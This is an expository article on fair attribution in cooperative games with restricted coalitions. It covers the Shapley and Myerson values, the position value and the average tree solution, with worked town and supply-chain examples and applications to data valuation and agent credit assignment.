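# Fair attribution in cooperative games when only some coalitions can form

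## Coalitions, worths and the ways coverage falls short

Cooperative game theory studies groups whose members act together and then divide what they produce. A standard way to divide it is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s. It credits each contributor by comparing what every possible group could achieve with and without them. Economists use it to divide shared costs and measure voting power. Machine-learning researchers use it to pay for training data, explain a model's predictions and credit the agents in a team.

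The calculation needs a figure for every group, and in many of these applications some of the figures do not exist. For example, two partners who can deal only through a third never work as a pair, and a service that checks data has nothing to do when there is no data. Other figures exist in principle but may be too expensive to find. Theorists have proposed several ways to divide the result despite these gaps, and they give participants different shares.

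### The game and its value

A game with transferable utility consists of a finite set N of n players and a characteristic function v that assigns a number to each subset of N. "Transferable" means that the players count their gains in one common unit, such as money, and can pass it freely among themselves. Any subset S is a coalition, and N itself is the grand coalition. The number v(S) is the worth of S. Algaba and van den Brink (2021) describe it in *Networks, Communication and Hierarchy* as the total payoff the members of S can obtain by agreeing to cooperate. The empty coalition has worth 0 by convention.

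When player i joins a coalition S, the total moves from v(S) to v(S ∪ {i}). The difference is i's marginal contribution to S, and it usually depends on who is already there. The Shapley value deals with this dependence by averaging. Let the players arrive one at a time, credit each with the marginal contribution he or she makes on arrival, and take the mean over all n! possible orders:

$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\big]$$

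Here π runs over the orders, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who arrive before i in order π. Many orders put the same set S ahead of i, so one can collect them and sum over coalitions instead:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\not\ni i}w_s\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],\qquad w_s=\frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!}$$

The sum runs over the coalitions S that leave out i, and s is the number of players in S. The weight $w_s$ is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. There are s! ways to arrange the players before i and (n − 1 − s)! ways to arrange those after i.

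A small game with players A, B and C illustrates both formulas. Links join A to B and B to C, but not A to C directly, so the coalition {A,C} cannot form. The players can represent three towns on a single road, with B in the middle, and the worths can represent what the towns save by sharing a water main. A town alone saves nothing, so v(A) = v(B) = v(C) = 0. The other two pairs have v(AB) = 60 and v(BC) = 30, and all three towns together have v(ABC) = 120.

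Suppose for the moment that it could, and that v(AC) were 90. The game would then be complete, and its six arrival orders would give these marginal contributions:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| B, C, A | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Sum | 330 | 150 | 240 |
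| Shapley value (sum ÷ 6) | 55 | 25 | 40 |

The subset formula gives the same result. For A, the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining B alone, 1/6 for joining C alone and 1/3 for joining both, so the value is 0 + 60/6 + 90/6 + (120 − 30)/3 = 10 + 15 + 30 = 55. B has the lowest value, despite sitting in the middle, because in this version A and C are already worth 90 together, so B adds only 30 when it arrives last.

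### The axioms and the appetite for data

The case for the Shapley value rests on axioms, although averaging over arrival orders is easy to picture. In *A value for n-person games* (1953), which made the value known, Shapley showed that three axioms determine it uniquely. Later writers usually split one of the three and count four.

Efficiency requires the shares to add up to v(N). Symmetry gives equal shares to two players who add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them. The null-player axiom gives nothing to a player who adds nothing to any coalition. Additivity requires that when two games with the same players are combined by adding their worths coalition by coalition, each player's share in the combined game equals the sum of that player's shares in the two games. *Linear and symmetric allocation methods for partially defined cooperative games* (Housman, 2001) illustrates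 additivity with waste collection and sewage treatment, which towns might settle as two bills or as one. The other three conditions do not single out a rule without additivity, though it sounds the least like a principle of fairness.

Symmetry and the null-player axiom both refer to every coalition, and the formula also depends on every coalition, though less visibly. For any set of players without i, there is some order in which exactly those players arrive before i, so every coalition's worth has a nonzero weight in i's value. Housman discusses an equivalent form of the formula. For each coalition size, it subtracts the average worth of the coalitions without the player from the average worth of those with the player, then averages these differences over the sizes. Every coalition's worth is therefore part of one of the averages. For A in the completed game, the differences are 0 at size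 one, 75 − 30 = 45 at size two and 120 at size three, and their mean is 55.

A game of n players has 2^n coalitions, counting the empty one, and each must be given a worth. That means eight worths for three players, 128 for seven, and more than a million for twenty. Černý (2022), in *Approximations of solution concepts of cooperative games*, lists this requirement among the main disadvantages of cooperative games as models of real problems.

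In *Values for cooperative games over graphs and games with inadmissible coalitions*, Hellman and Peretz (2018) point out that the picture of players arriving one by one came after Shapley's proof, and that it assumes every set of players can be a coalition, players join but never leave, and they join one at a time. The first assumption fails most often in practice.

### Who the players are

In data valuation, the players are suppliers of training data. In *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026), several data owners pool their datasets for a common learning task, and a coalition's worth is the utility of its pooled data. In *Rethinking Data Value*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) determine a coalition's worth by training a model on its data bundles with a fixed procedure and measuring the model's performance. Their empty coalition is a baseline model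 whose performance need not be zero, so the players divide the improvement over the baseline. With ten suppliers, evaluating every nonempty coalition takes 1,023 training runs.

When cooperative games are used to explain a model's predictions, the players are the model's input features, such as the applicant's income and age in a credit model. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) treats subsets of features as coalitions and the predictive content of each subset as its payoff. For a single prediction, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) defines the amount to divide as the difference between the model's prediction with all the feature values and its prediction with none.

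The players can also be agents in a working team. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a stock-trading system made of seven language-model agents. Three analysts read news, price history and company accounts. Three more agents turn these analyses into a bullish, a bearish and a neutral outlook, and a trader bases its decisions on these outlooks. The worth of a coalition is its Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. Xia and colleagues want the Shapley value so they can find the weakest agent and rewrite its instructions. With seven agents there are 128 coalitions, and each evaluation requires paid calls to a language model.

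### Why a worth may be missing

Coverage is the share of coalitions whose worth is defined and known. The classical theory assumes that coverage is complete, but it can be incomplete for quite different reasons.

Algaba and van den Brink observe that in most economic and political organisations, some coalitions cannot form. They survey two broad sources of this restriction: communication networks, in which players cooperate only if a chain of links connects them, and hierarchies, in which a player may need a superior's permission. Hellman and Peretz add the examples of a job seeker who shares no language with anyone at the firm, supply routes that do not meet, and social taboos. The coalitions that can form are called feasible. In Hellman and Peretz's model, v is defined only on feasible coalitions, so the others have no worth, rather than a worth of zero.

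Other coalitions can be listed but produce nothing that one could sensibly measure. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a label audit, a service that checks the labels in a training set for errors. The production records show what the data achieve alone and with the audit, but not what the audit achieves with no data to check. The number an analyst supplies for that case changes how the credit is split between the two. Features raise a similar difficulty because most models are designed for a full set of inputs. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* acknowledges that one must therefore decide how the model is to predict when some inputs are unknown. The trading team has the same problem with a coalition of the trader alone, because the trader works from the outlooks and would have none to read.

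The remaining gaps arise because some worths are unknown. Housman considers joint projects in which finding each worth would take an extensive engineering or accounting study, and the number of studies grows exponentially with the number of players. Secrecy can also leave worths unknown. *Player-centered incomplete cooperative games* (Černý and Grabisch, 2023) analyses games as one player sees them, for instance a firm whose competitors reveal their plans only to their partners. That firm knows the worths of only the coalitions it belongs to and the empty coalition, so its coverage is just over half.

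The remedy for a missing worth depends on why it is missing, even when the games have the same mathematical form. *A Partially Defined Game with Payments* (Masuya, 2024) calls games with unknown worths and games with impossible coalitions mathematically equivalent, which is true in the sense that both consist of a function defined on only some subsets of the players.

An unmeasured worth is a fact that somebody could discover, and general knowledge about the game can narrow it down. If the game is superadditive, meaning that separate coalitions are worth at least as much merged as they are in total apart, the known worths put limits on the unknown one. Černý finds it "hardly satisfactory" to ignore unknown worths or replace them with zero, as many models do, because nothing guarantees that the substitute is close to the true worth.

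Players can also pay to learn missing worths, as in a problem Masuya constructs. Four players have 25 to divide, and at first they know only what each earns alone. Learning the worths of all the pairs costs 1 and learning those of the triples costs another 4, which reduces the total to 24 and then to 20. Masuya's rule splits equally whatever the known smaller coalitions do not account for. Player 4, who earns nothing alone, therefore receives 2.75 at the start, 0.25 once the pairs are known and 0 at the end, because the last cost cancels the small claim that remained. Better information gives the division a firmer basis but leaves less to divide, so the players need a rule for when to stop.

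This trade-off does not arise for a coalition that cannot form, because there is no worth to obtain. Černý's complaint also has little force there, since a substitute cannot misstate a worth that does not exist. Anyone who assigns such a coalition a worth has to defend the number as a fair convention rather than an accurate estimate. The label audit is an intermediate case. One could run the audit software on an empty file, or give a model average values in place of the missing features, and record the output. But the result would depend on the substitute chosen, and further measurement would not show which substitute was right.

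The boundaries are not always sharp. Hellman and Peretz count a coalition as inadmissible when forming it would cost too much, while Housman's coalitions could form but cost too much to study. Cost is the obstacle in both cases, but only Housman's coalitions have a worth that could be estimated.

### The example with its gap

In the A–B–C example, seven of the eight coalitions have a worth. The eighth, {A,C}, cannot form, and the 90 used for it above was invented. Without that number, the second and third arrivals in the orders A, C, B and C, A, B have no marginal contributions to average, which affects all three players. Raising v(AC) by 6 units increases the Shapley values of A and C by 1 unit each and reduces B's by 2, so the choice of v(AC) affects how much B receives for being in the middle.

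There are four ways to handle a coalition whose worth is missing. The first computes a worth from the feasible coalitions and applies the Shapley formula to the resulting restricted game. The Myerson value does this by giving a disconnected coalition the sum of what its connected parts earn. The second leaves the worth missing and averages only over feasible orders, those in which the players present form a feasible coalition at every step. The third treats the worth as unknown and finds which shares are possible across all admissible completions, meaning all the ways of assigning the missing worths that are consistent with what is known about the game. The fourth redefines absence by putting a reference state in the absent player's place, which gives every coalition a worth. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the behaviour of groups of agents, does this by having the agents outside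 a coalition follow a baseline policy.

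## The Myerson value: a disconnected coalition earns what its parts earn

In 1977 the economist Roger Myerson worked out the first of these approaches for players who can cooperate only through links. In *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (reprinted as Myerson, 2003), he looked for a rule that gives each player a payoff under every possible pattern of links, and proved that only one such rule is fair by his definition.

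The players are the nodes of a graph, and a link joins any two who can deal with each other directly. A coalition is connected when each member can reach every other along a chain of links that passes only through members. In the A–B–C example, {A,C} is disconnected because the only chain from A to C passes through B.

Every coalition splits into components, its largest connected parts. The members of a component can coordinate, but separate components cannot, so a disconnected coalition earns whatever its components earn apart. If L is the set of links and $C_L(S)$ is the set of components of S, the restricted game is

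$$v^L(S)=\sum_{T\in C_L(S)}v(T)$$

A connected coalition has a single component and keeps its own worth. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this restricted game, $\mu(v,L)=\phi(v^L)$.

In the example, the worth of {A,C} becomes v(A) + v(C) = 0. Four of the six arrival orders give the same marginal contributions as when {A,C} was worth 90. In the other two, A, C, B and C, A, B, the second town to arrive now adds nothing and B then adds 120. B's total over the six orders rises from 150 to 330, while A's falls from 330 to 240 and C's from 240 to 150. Dividing by six gives A 40, B 55 and C 25. B, the town in the middle, had the smallest share before and now has the largest, because no one saves anything without it.

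In a superadditive game, a disconnected coalition that did manage to form would earn at least the sum of its components' worths. Myerson's rule therefore credits separated players only with what they are certain to get, excluding any gains from cooperation they cannot carry out. A simpler convention, which Skibski, Michalak and colleagues (2014) trace to Amer and Giménez in *Algorithms for the Shapley and Myerson Values in Graph-restricted Games*, gives every disconnected coalition a worth of 0. The two conventions agree in the example only because no town saves anything alone. Suppose instead that A alone saved 12. Under the zero convention, C would have a marginal contribution of −12 on joining A, even though A could still save 12 on its own, whereas under Myerson's rule C would add 0.

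### Groups that do not pay each other

Three years before Myerson's paper, Aumann and Dreze (1974) treated a simpler restriction in *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures*. They sort the players into fixed groups and rule out payments between groups, so each group divides exactly its own worth. They keep additivity and the null-player axiom, and they require symmetry only among members of the same group. The only rule that meets these conditions is to compute the Shapley value inside each group as if the other groups did not exist. With the groups {A,B} and {C}, A and B get 30 each and C gets 0.

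This rule is the Myerson value of a particular kind of graph. Link every pair of players within a group, and put no links between groups. Any coalition S then breaks up into the members it has in each group, and those members are connected because they are all linked directly. If the groups are $B_1,\dots,B_p$, the restricted game is

$$v^L(S)=\sum_{k=1}^{p}v(S\cap B_k)$$

By additivity, the Shapley value of this sum is the sum of the Shapley values of its terms. In the term for group $B_k$, everyone outside the group is a null player and gets nothing. So each player gets their Shapley value within their own group, as in Aumann and Dreze's theorem.

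A graph can show that the towns A and C work together only when B is present, which fixed groups cannot do. If A, B and C formed one group, {A,C} would count as a feasible coalition and would need a worth. If any of them were in a different group, the three could never earn 120 together.

### Two axioms

The first of Myerson's two conditions is component efficiency, which requires the members of each component of the whole graph to share exactly that component's worth. This is ordinary efficiency when the graph connects everyone, but otherwise the total allocated depends on the links.

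*Downsian Competition for the Myerson Value* (Kishishita, 2026) builds an election model on this dependence. Parties choose positions on a line from 0 to 1, and two parties are linked if they stand within a distance d of each other. A coalition is worth 1 if it holds more than half the seats, 1/2 if it holds exactly half, and 0 otherwise. Suppose two parties stand at 1/4 and two at 3/4, each with a quarter of the seats, and d is below 1/2. The graph has two components worth 1/2 each, and every party gets 1/4. If the four parties instead take four different positions and d shrinks towards 0, every link disappears, and all four get nothing unless one has a majority by itself. Parties that want bargaining power therefore have a reason to stay within d of one another. In the only symmetric equilibrium with four parties, two pairs settle exactly d apart around the centre, so the pairs stand closer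 together when d is smaller and parties find it harder to talk.

The second condition is fairness. Cutting a link must change the payoffs of the two players it joins by the same amount. For a rule X and a link ij, this means

$$X_i(L)-X_i(L\setminus ij)=X_j(L)-X_j(L\setminus ij)$$

Myerson's 1980 sequel, *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules*, bases fairness on what he calls the equal-gains principle: two people who cooperate should benefit equally, relative to what each would have without their cooperation. He acknowledges that this means comparing one person's gain with another's, which decision theory alone does not justify. In a game with transferable utility, payoffs are already measured in a common unit, so the comparison at least has a clear meaning.

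For the three towns, these two conditions are enough to find every payoff without averaging over orders:

| Links present | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A–B only | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| B–C only | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| A–B and B–C | 40 | 55 | 25 |

With no links, each town is its own component and earns 0. A single link between A and B must benefit both equally, and they have 60 to share, so each gets 30. By the same reasoning, B and C get 15 each if theirs is the only link. Now take the graph with both links. Cutting A–B would leave A with 0 and B with 15, so fairness requires A's payoff to be 15 below B's. Cutting B–C would leave B with 30 and C with 0, so C's payoff must be 30 below B's. The three payoffs add up to 120, so A gets 40, B gets 55 and C gets 25, and the calculation doesn't require a worth for {A,C}.

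### Why only one rule is fair

The general proof builds up from smaller graphs in the same way. Suppose two rules, X and Y, both satisfy component efficiency and fairness but disagree on some graph. Among the graphs on which they disagree, choose one with the fewest links. It must have at least one link, because on a graph with no links, component efficiency gives each player i the amount v(i) under both rules.

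Take any link ij in this graph. Removing it produces a graph with fewer links, on which X and Y agree. Fairness fixes the difference between i's and j's payoffs at whatever it was on that smaller graph. The two rules therefore agree on the difference:

$$X_i(L)-X_j(L)=Y_i(L)-Y_j(L)$$

Rearranging this shows that the payoff under X minus the payoff under Y is the same for i and j. The players in a component are connected by links, so this difference is the same for all of them. Both rules give the component a total equal to its worth, so the difference must be zero. X and Y therefore agree, which contradicts the assumption.

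The Shapley value of the restricted game meets both conditions, so such a rule exists. Components of the whole graph never affect each other's worths, so each component's members share its worth, as with fixed groups. To check fairness, we compare the restricted games before and after the link between i and j is cut. A coalition's worth can change only if it contains both players. In the game whose worths are these changes, neither player adds anything to a coalition without the other. They are therefore symmetric, as Algaba and van den Brink point out, and the Shapley value of this game gives them equal amounts.

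Myerson's axioms do not include additivity or the null-player axiom. The Myerson value is still additive when the graph is fixed, but it satisfies the null-player axiom only in the restricted game. A player who adds nothing to any coalition in the original game can still earn something by connecting others. Shapley's axioms relate payoffs in different games, whereas Myerson's fairness axiom keeps the game fixed and relates payoffs under different graphs. This matters because Shapley's axioms, restated for games with infeasible coalitions, do not always determine a single rule, as Hellman and Peretz proved. The drawback is that anyone who accepts the 40, 55 and 25 as fair must also have a view about what the towns should get if a link were missing.

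That view includes an assumption about bargaining. Navarro (2008) observes that fairness gives the two players on a link equal bargaining power, assuming that the only threat either can make is to break that link. Myerson's 1980 paper allows for unequal power by putting a positive weight on each player's gain and equalising the weighted gains. Exactly one rule again satisfies the conditions for any fixed set of weights. Suppose B gains twice as much as its partner from every link. B then gets 40 of the 60 when it is linked only to A, and 20 of the 30 when it is linked only to C. With both links, A gets 27.5, B gets 75 and C gets 17.5. B's payoff is 20 higher than under equal weights, although the graph and the worths are unchanged.

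In the 1980 paper, Myerson considers a larger threat than cutting one link, in which a player withdraws from every joint arrangement at once. A rule has balanced contributions if i loses as much from j's withdrawal as j loses from i's. For the three towns, C's withdrawal would reduce A's payoff from 40 to 30, and A's withdrawal would reduce C's from 25 to 15, so each would lose 10 even though they have no link. Myerson proves that the fair rule is the only component-efficient rule with this property, so component efficiency combined with either fairness or balanced contributions determines the Myerson value. The result extends to conferences, his term for meetings of two or more players that take place only if all of them attend, and to games in which players cannot transfer payoffs.

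*Bargaining in Networks and the Myerson Value* (Navarro and Perea, 2001) also gives the value some support by modelling the bargaining itself. Linked players agree on the difference between their payoffs, and each component then divides what it earns accordingly. This procedure leads to the Myerson value if the graph has no cycles and the game is strictly convex, meaning that a player adds more to a larger coalition. The three-town graph has no cycles, but many real networks do.

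### What a link does to the players it joins

Fairness requires that adding a link change the payoffs of the two players it joins by the same amount, but that change could be a loss. Myerson's second theorem shows that in superadditive games, adding a link never lowers the payoff of either player it joins.

For graphs, this follows from the marginal contributions. Let i and j form a new link, and let i join a coalition S. If j is not in S, the link makes no difference. If j is in S, the link does not change the worth of S before i arrives. After i arrives, the link may merge two components into one, and by superadditivity the merged component is worth at least as much as the two apart. Each of i's marginal contributions therefore stays the same or rises, and so does their average. The same argument applies to j.

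Other players have no such protection. Suppose A and C build a direct road and can save 90 together. The graph is then complete, so every coalition is feasible and the Myerson value equals the Shapley value of 55, 25 and 40. A and C each gain 15 from the road. B loses 30 because the others no longer need it as a go-between.

The theorem also applies to only one link at a time, and a series of links can leave the players who form them worse off. *Endogenous Formation of Links Between Players and of Coalitions* (Aumann and Myerson, 2003) discusses a game in which a single player earns 0, any pair earns 60 and all three earn 72. Players 1 and 2 meet first and take 30 each. Aumann and Myerson expect them to stop there, because if player 3 joined, all three would be in the same position and could expect 24 each.

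Computing the Myerson value after each link shows how this is compatible with the theorem. If player 2 now links to player 3, player 2 rises from 30 to 44 and player 3 from 0 to 14, while player 1 drops from 30 to 14. Players 1 and 3 can then gain 10 each by linking, which brings everyone to 24. Each link benefits both players who make it, but players 1 and 2 each finish with 6 less than they had at the start. If player 2 foresees this, it will turn down the link to player 3, and the players will collect only 60 of the possible 72.

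Later work found more cases of both kinds. In *On the Stability of Cooperation Structures*, Haeringer (2003) lets players choose their links independently, with the Myerson value as the payoff. The complete graph is stable in a class of games much larger than the superadditive ones, but players who respond to each other's current choices can settle on a stable graph that is worse for everyone than another. In *An Incomplete Cooperation Structure for a Voting Game Can Be Strategically Stable*, Feinberg (1998) answers a question that Aumann and Myerson left open, with a voting game in which a stable graph connects the players but lacks some links. So a link may be missing because players decided against it, rather than for a physical reason like the missing road between A and C. A division that takes the graph as given then rewards them for that decision.

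### A supply chain with a choice of route

A larger example from Algaba and van den Brink shows how the rule treats intermediaries who can replace each other. A factory (player 1) makes a product that a retailer (player 5) can sell for a profit of 1. The product travels through one of two distributors (players 2 and 3) to a wholesaler (player 4), who delivers it to the retailer. The links are 1–2, 1–3, 2–4, 3–4 and 4–5.

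In the original game, any coalition with both the factory and the retailer is worth 1, and the Shapley value gives each of those two players 1/2. In the restricted game, the factory and the retailer are worth nothing together unless the wholesaler and at least one distributor connect them, so only {1,2,4,5}, {1,3,4,5} and the grand coalition are worth 1.

A distributor adds value only when the factory, wholesaler and retailer have all arrived and the other distributor has not. This happens in 3! × 1! of the 5! orders, or one in twenty, so each distributor gets 1/20. Every successful coalition needs the factory, wholesaler and retailer, so they split the remaining 18/20 equally and get 3/10 each.

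The wholesaler produces nothing and sells nothing to consumers, but it gets as much as the factory. This is plausible as a forecast of bargaining, since the wholesaler can stop the whole trade, but it would be an odd measure of effort or cost, because neither enters the calculation. Competition also has a large effect. If distributor 3 lost its link to the factory, all four remaining players on the route would be indispensable and would get 1/4 each. Distributor 2's payoff would increase fivefold without any change in its work. Distributor 3 and the factory would each lose 1/20, as fairness requires, leaving distributor 3 with nothing and taking the factory from 3/10 to 1/4.

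### Computing the value exactly

The restricted game has a worth for every coalition, but all of these worths come from connected ones. One can therefore write the Myerson value using connected coalitions alone. Tarkowski, Matejczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value*, use a formula of this kind that Skibski and co-authors derived. Let N(C) be the neighbours of C, meaning the players outside C who have a link to someone in it. Write c for the number of players in C and b for the number of neighbours. Then

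$$\mu_i=\sum_{C\ni i}\frac{(c-1)!\,b!}{(c+b)!}\,v(C)\;-\sum_{C:\,i\in N(C)}\frac{c!\,(b-1)!}{(c+b)!}\,v(C)$$

where both sums run over connected coalitions. The weights come from the arrival orders. C appears as a component at some point in an order if all its members arrive before any of its neighbours. The member who arrives last completes C and gets credit for v(C), and the first fraction is the share of orders in which that member is i. The neighbour who arrives first absorbs C into something larger, so v(C) counts against that neighbour, and the second fraction is the share of orders in which it is i.

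In the example, the coalition {A,B} adds 60/6 = 10 to A's value, and the grand coalition adds 120/3 = 40. The coalition {B,C} subtracts 30/3 = 10 because A is its neighbour. The total is 40, as before.

How much this saves depends on the graph. Twenty players have 1,048,575 nonempty coalitions. If the players stand in a line, each linked to the next, the connected coalitions are the 210 unbroken stretches of the line. If instead one hub is linked to each of the other 19 players, the connected coalitions are the 2^19 = 524,288 sets that include the hub, plus the other 19 players on their own, for a total of 524,307. Both graphs have 19 links, the fewest that can connect 20 players, but about 0.02% of coalitions are connected in the line and 50% in the star. The number of links is therefore a poor guide to the work involved. When each worth requires a training run or an engineering study, only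 the line is manageable.

An algorithm also has to find the connected coalitions without checking every subset. Skibski and colleagues do this with a depth-first search, which follows one chain of links as far as it goes before it backs up. It starts with a coalition of one player and examines that player's links in turn. When a link leads to a new player, the search splits into two branches, one that adds the new player and continues from there, and one that permanently excludes them. Once a player's links run out, the search returns to the previous player on the chain. When it has backed up past the starting player, the coalition is complete. The search then repeats from another starting player, with all earlier starting players excluded so that no coalition comes up twice.

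In the A–B–C example, the search starts at B, which has the most links. Including or excluding A and then C produces {B}, {A,B}, {B,C} and {A,B,C}. With B excluded, starting from A gives {A} and starting from C gives {C}. The search never generates {A,C}.

The running time is at most proportional to the number of connected coalitions times the number of links. Skibski and colleagues compared their depth-first search with the fastest earlier method, which expands a coalition by whole sets of neighbours at a time. They tested both on random networks in which a few players have many links, using 500 networks for each size from 20 to 30 players. Their search was about 2.4 times faster at every size, and at 30 players it took 67 seconds on average, against 161 for the earlier method. They used this search to build the first dedicated algorithm for the Myerson value on arbitrary graphs. However,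 the speed-up is only a constant factor. It does not reduce the number of connected coalitions, which can still double with each player added to a star.

### Estimating it from samples

For larger networks, one can average over a random sample instead. Tarkowski and colleagues compare three ways to do so. The simplest imitates random arrival orders by drawing a coalition size, with all sizes equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. It records what each player would add to that coalition in the restricted game. Their hybrid method computes contributions to the smallest and largest coalitions exactly and samples only those in between. The exact part takes little computation because there are few coalitions at either end, but these carry a lot of weight. In a game of 15 players, for example, a player's contributions to the empty coalition and to the group of all the others account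 for 2/15 of the total weight in its average. The third method draws coalitions at random, discards the disconnected ones and applies the formula for connected coalitions.

The tests used 15-player games, small enough to compute the true values for comparison. The hybrid gave the most accurate results. Sampling connected coalitions takes less time per draw, but it still did worse when all the methods had the same running time. Its weakness is clearest on sparse graphs. In the 20-player line, only about one random coalition in 5,000 is connected, so nearly every draw is wasted.

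The number of samples needed also depends on the graph. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the estimate from random orders will be within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples m satisfies

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{r^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Here r is the gap between a player's largest and smallest marginal contributions. Tarkowski and colleagues give an example in which a restricted game has a much larger gap than the original. Five players form a star, and a coalition of s players is worth s². Without the graph, a player adds between 1 and 9. In the restricted game, the four outer players are worth only 1 each without the hub, so the hub adds 21 by raising the total from 4 to 25. The gap grows from 8 to 20, and the required sample grows by a factor of 6.25. The hub, whose position matters most, therefore needs about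 2,950 samples instead of about 470 for an error of at most 0.5 with 95% probability.

### When separated parts affect each other

The restricted game adds up the components' worths as if each component's worth did not depend on what anyone outside it does. This is reasonable for towns that share a water main, provided that one town's arrangements do not affect another's, but groups often do affect each other. De Clippel and Serrano (2005) give examples from markets, politics and public goods. The success of a group of firms can depend on how far its competitors cooperate, and the power of a political alliance can depend on how well rival parties coordinate. Someone who refuses to help pay for a public good benefits more if the others cooperate to provide it.

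Now suppose that A and C draw on the same underground water, and that without B to connect them, each pumps in a way that raises the other's costs by 6. Either town still saves 0 when the other is idle, so the sum over components remains 0. But when both are active and separate, they save −12 together. Using −12 instead of 0 changes the payoffs to A 38, B 59 and C 23. B's link is worth more because it also ends this harm, and the Myerson value leaves this out of B's payoff. If the separated towns helped each other instead, B's payoff under the Myerson value would be too high.

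The restricted game also records only whether a coalition is connected, not how its members are linked. Adding a direct link between A and C would not change the 120 that all three towns save, even if the link cost money to build or kept the water running when another pipe failed.

A game in partition function form handles effects between separate groups by letting a coalition's worth depend on how everyone else is grouped. It requires many more worths than an ordinary game, and it weakens the case for any single rule. Skibski shows in his doctoral thesis that Shapley's axioms, translated directly to such games, allow a family of values, and that each way of defining a marginal contribution picks out one of them. There is more than one way to define it because, when a player leaves a coalition, the worth of those who remain depends on where the player goes. To say what C adds to a coalition,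 one must first decide whether C would otherwise sit idle, pump alone or join some other group.

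## Other rules for graphs and hierarchies

Under the Myerson value, B's place in the middle matters only because some coalitions earn nothing without B. In *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, Casajus and Kohl (2013) give a game in which the middle position makes no difference. Three players are linked in a line, and they earn 1 if all three cooperate and nothing otherwise. All three are indispensable, so the Myerson value gives each of them 1/3, even though only the middle player is directly linked to both others. Other rules use the same graph but give position more weight.

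### Crediting the links

The position value treats the links as the players. Meessen proposed it in a Dutch thesis in 1988, and Borm, Owen and Tijs (1992), in *On the position value for communication situations*, made it widely known. For any set of links E, the link game records what the players would earn in total if only those links existed. Each player then receives half the Shapley value of every link they have:

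$$r(E)=\sum_{T\in C_E(N)}v(T),\qquad \pi_i=\tfrac12\sum_{\ell\ni i}\phi_\ell(r)$$

In Casajus and Kohl's three-player line, neither link produces anything without the other, so each has a value of 1/2. The middle player gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. The link game must have a value of 0 when there are no links, so if players earn something alone, one subtracts those amounts first and adds them back at the end.

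For the three towns, the A–B link alone produces 60, the B–C link alone produces 30 and both together produce 120. A–B adds 60 if it comes first and 90 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 75. B–C adds 30 or 60, so its value is 45. Splitting each link's value equally between its two towns gives A 37.5, B 60 and C 22.5.

B's 60 is half of the total, and it would be half whatever the pairs were worth, because every link has B at one end. If v(AB) rose to 100, A would get 47.5 and C 12.5, but B would still get 60. The hub of any star also gets half, which is generous if the hub only passes things on. The equal split between a link's two ends is a choice. *A Family of Position Values for Directed Communication Situations*, by Gavilán, Manuel and van den Brink, lets the two ends of a directed link receive different shares.

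The payoffs also depend on what counts as one link. *A position value for multigraphs* (Gavilán, Manuel and Martín, 2025) allows several links between the same two players. Suppose two pipes connect A and B. If the connection needs both pipes, A gets 40 and C gets 20. If either pipe is enough, each is replaceable, and A gets 35 and C gets 25.

*A characterization of the position value* (Slikker, 2005) shows that the position value is the only rule that satisfies component efficiency and balanced link contributions. The second condition concerns the total payoff one player loses when each of another player's links is cut separately. For any two players, this total must be the same when they swap roles. Cutting A–B lowers A's payoff by 37.5 and cutting B–C lowers it by 7.5, so A loses 45 in total from cuts to B's links. A has only one link, and cutting it lowers B's payoff from 60 to 15, also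 a loss of 45. The rule rewards players with more links because they have more ways to reduce the payoffs of others.

Part of B's payoff may be a fee for connecting the other two players. *Marginality and the position value* (Manuel, Ortega and del Pozo, 2022) calculates this fee for three players in a line who exchange messages, with a worth of 1 for each pair that can communicate. The middle player gets 1.5 of the total of 3, of which 1 comes from its own messages and 0.5 from carrying messages between the ends. The calculation uses the worth that the two ends would have if they could reach each other. In the example of the towns, that worth is v(AC), which does not exist. B gets 60 whatever v(AC) is, but the connection fee would be 45 of that if v(AC) were 90 and 0 if v(AC) were 0.

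### Averaging over trees

In *The average tree solution for cycle-free graph games*, Herings, van der Laan and Talman (2008) propose a rule for graphs without cycles. Choosing one player as the root and pointing every link away from that player turns the graph into a tree. Each player then gets the worth of the group containing that player and everyone below, minus what the separate branches below would earn without the player. A player's final payoff is the average of these amounts over all choices of root.

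| Root | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Average | 30 | 70 | 20 |

With A at the root, for example, C is at the bottom and gets v(C) = 0, B gets v(BC) − v(C) = 30, and A gets the remaining 90.

On a connected graph without cycles, the average tree solution uses only the worths of the grand coalition and of the two sides of each link. A graph of this kind with n players has n − 1 links, so the rule needs 2n − 1 worths. For 20 players in a star, that is 39 worths, while the Myerson value needs more than half a million. This is a strong practical argument for the average tree solution when each worth requires a training run.

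Its fairness condition, component fairness, compares the groups on either side of a link, whereas Myerson's compares only the two players who made the link. When a link disappears, the players on one side must lose as much on average as the players on the other. The A–B link raises the total by 90, from the 30 that B and C can save without A to 120. A gains 30 from it, and B and C together gain 60, an average of 30 each. Herings and colleagues prove that component efficiency and component fairness determine the rule. It is debatable whether C should count as fully as B in dividing the gains from a link that C does not hold.

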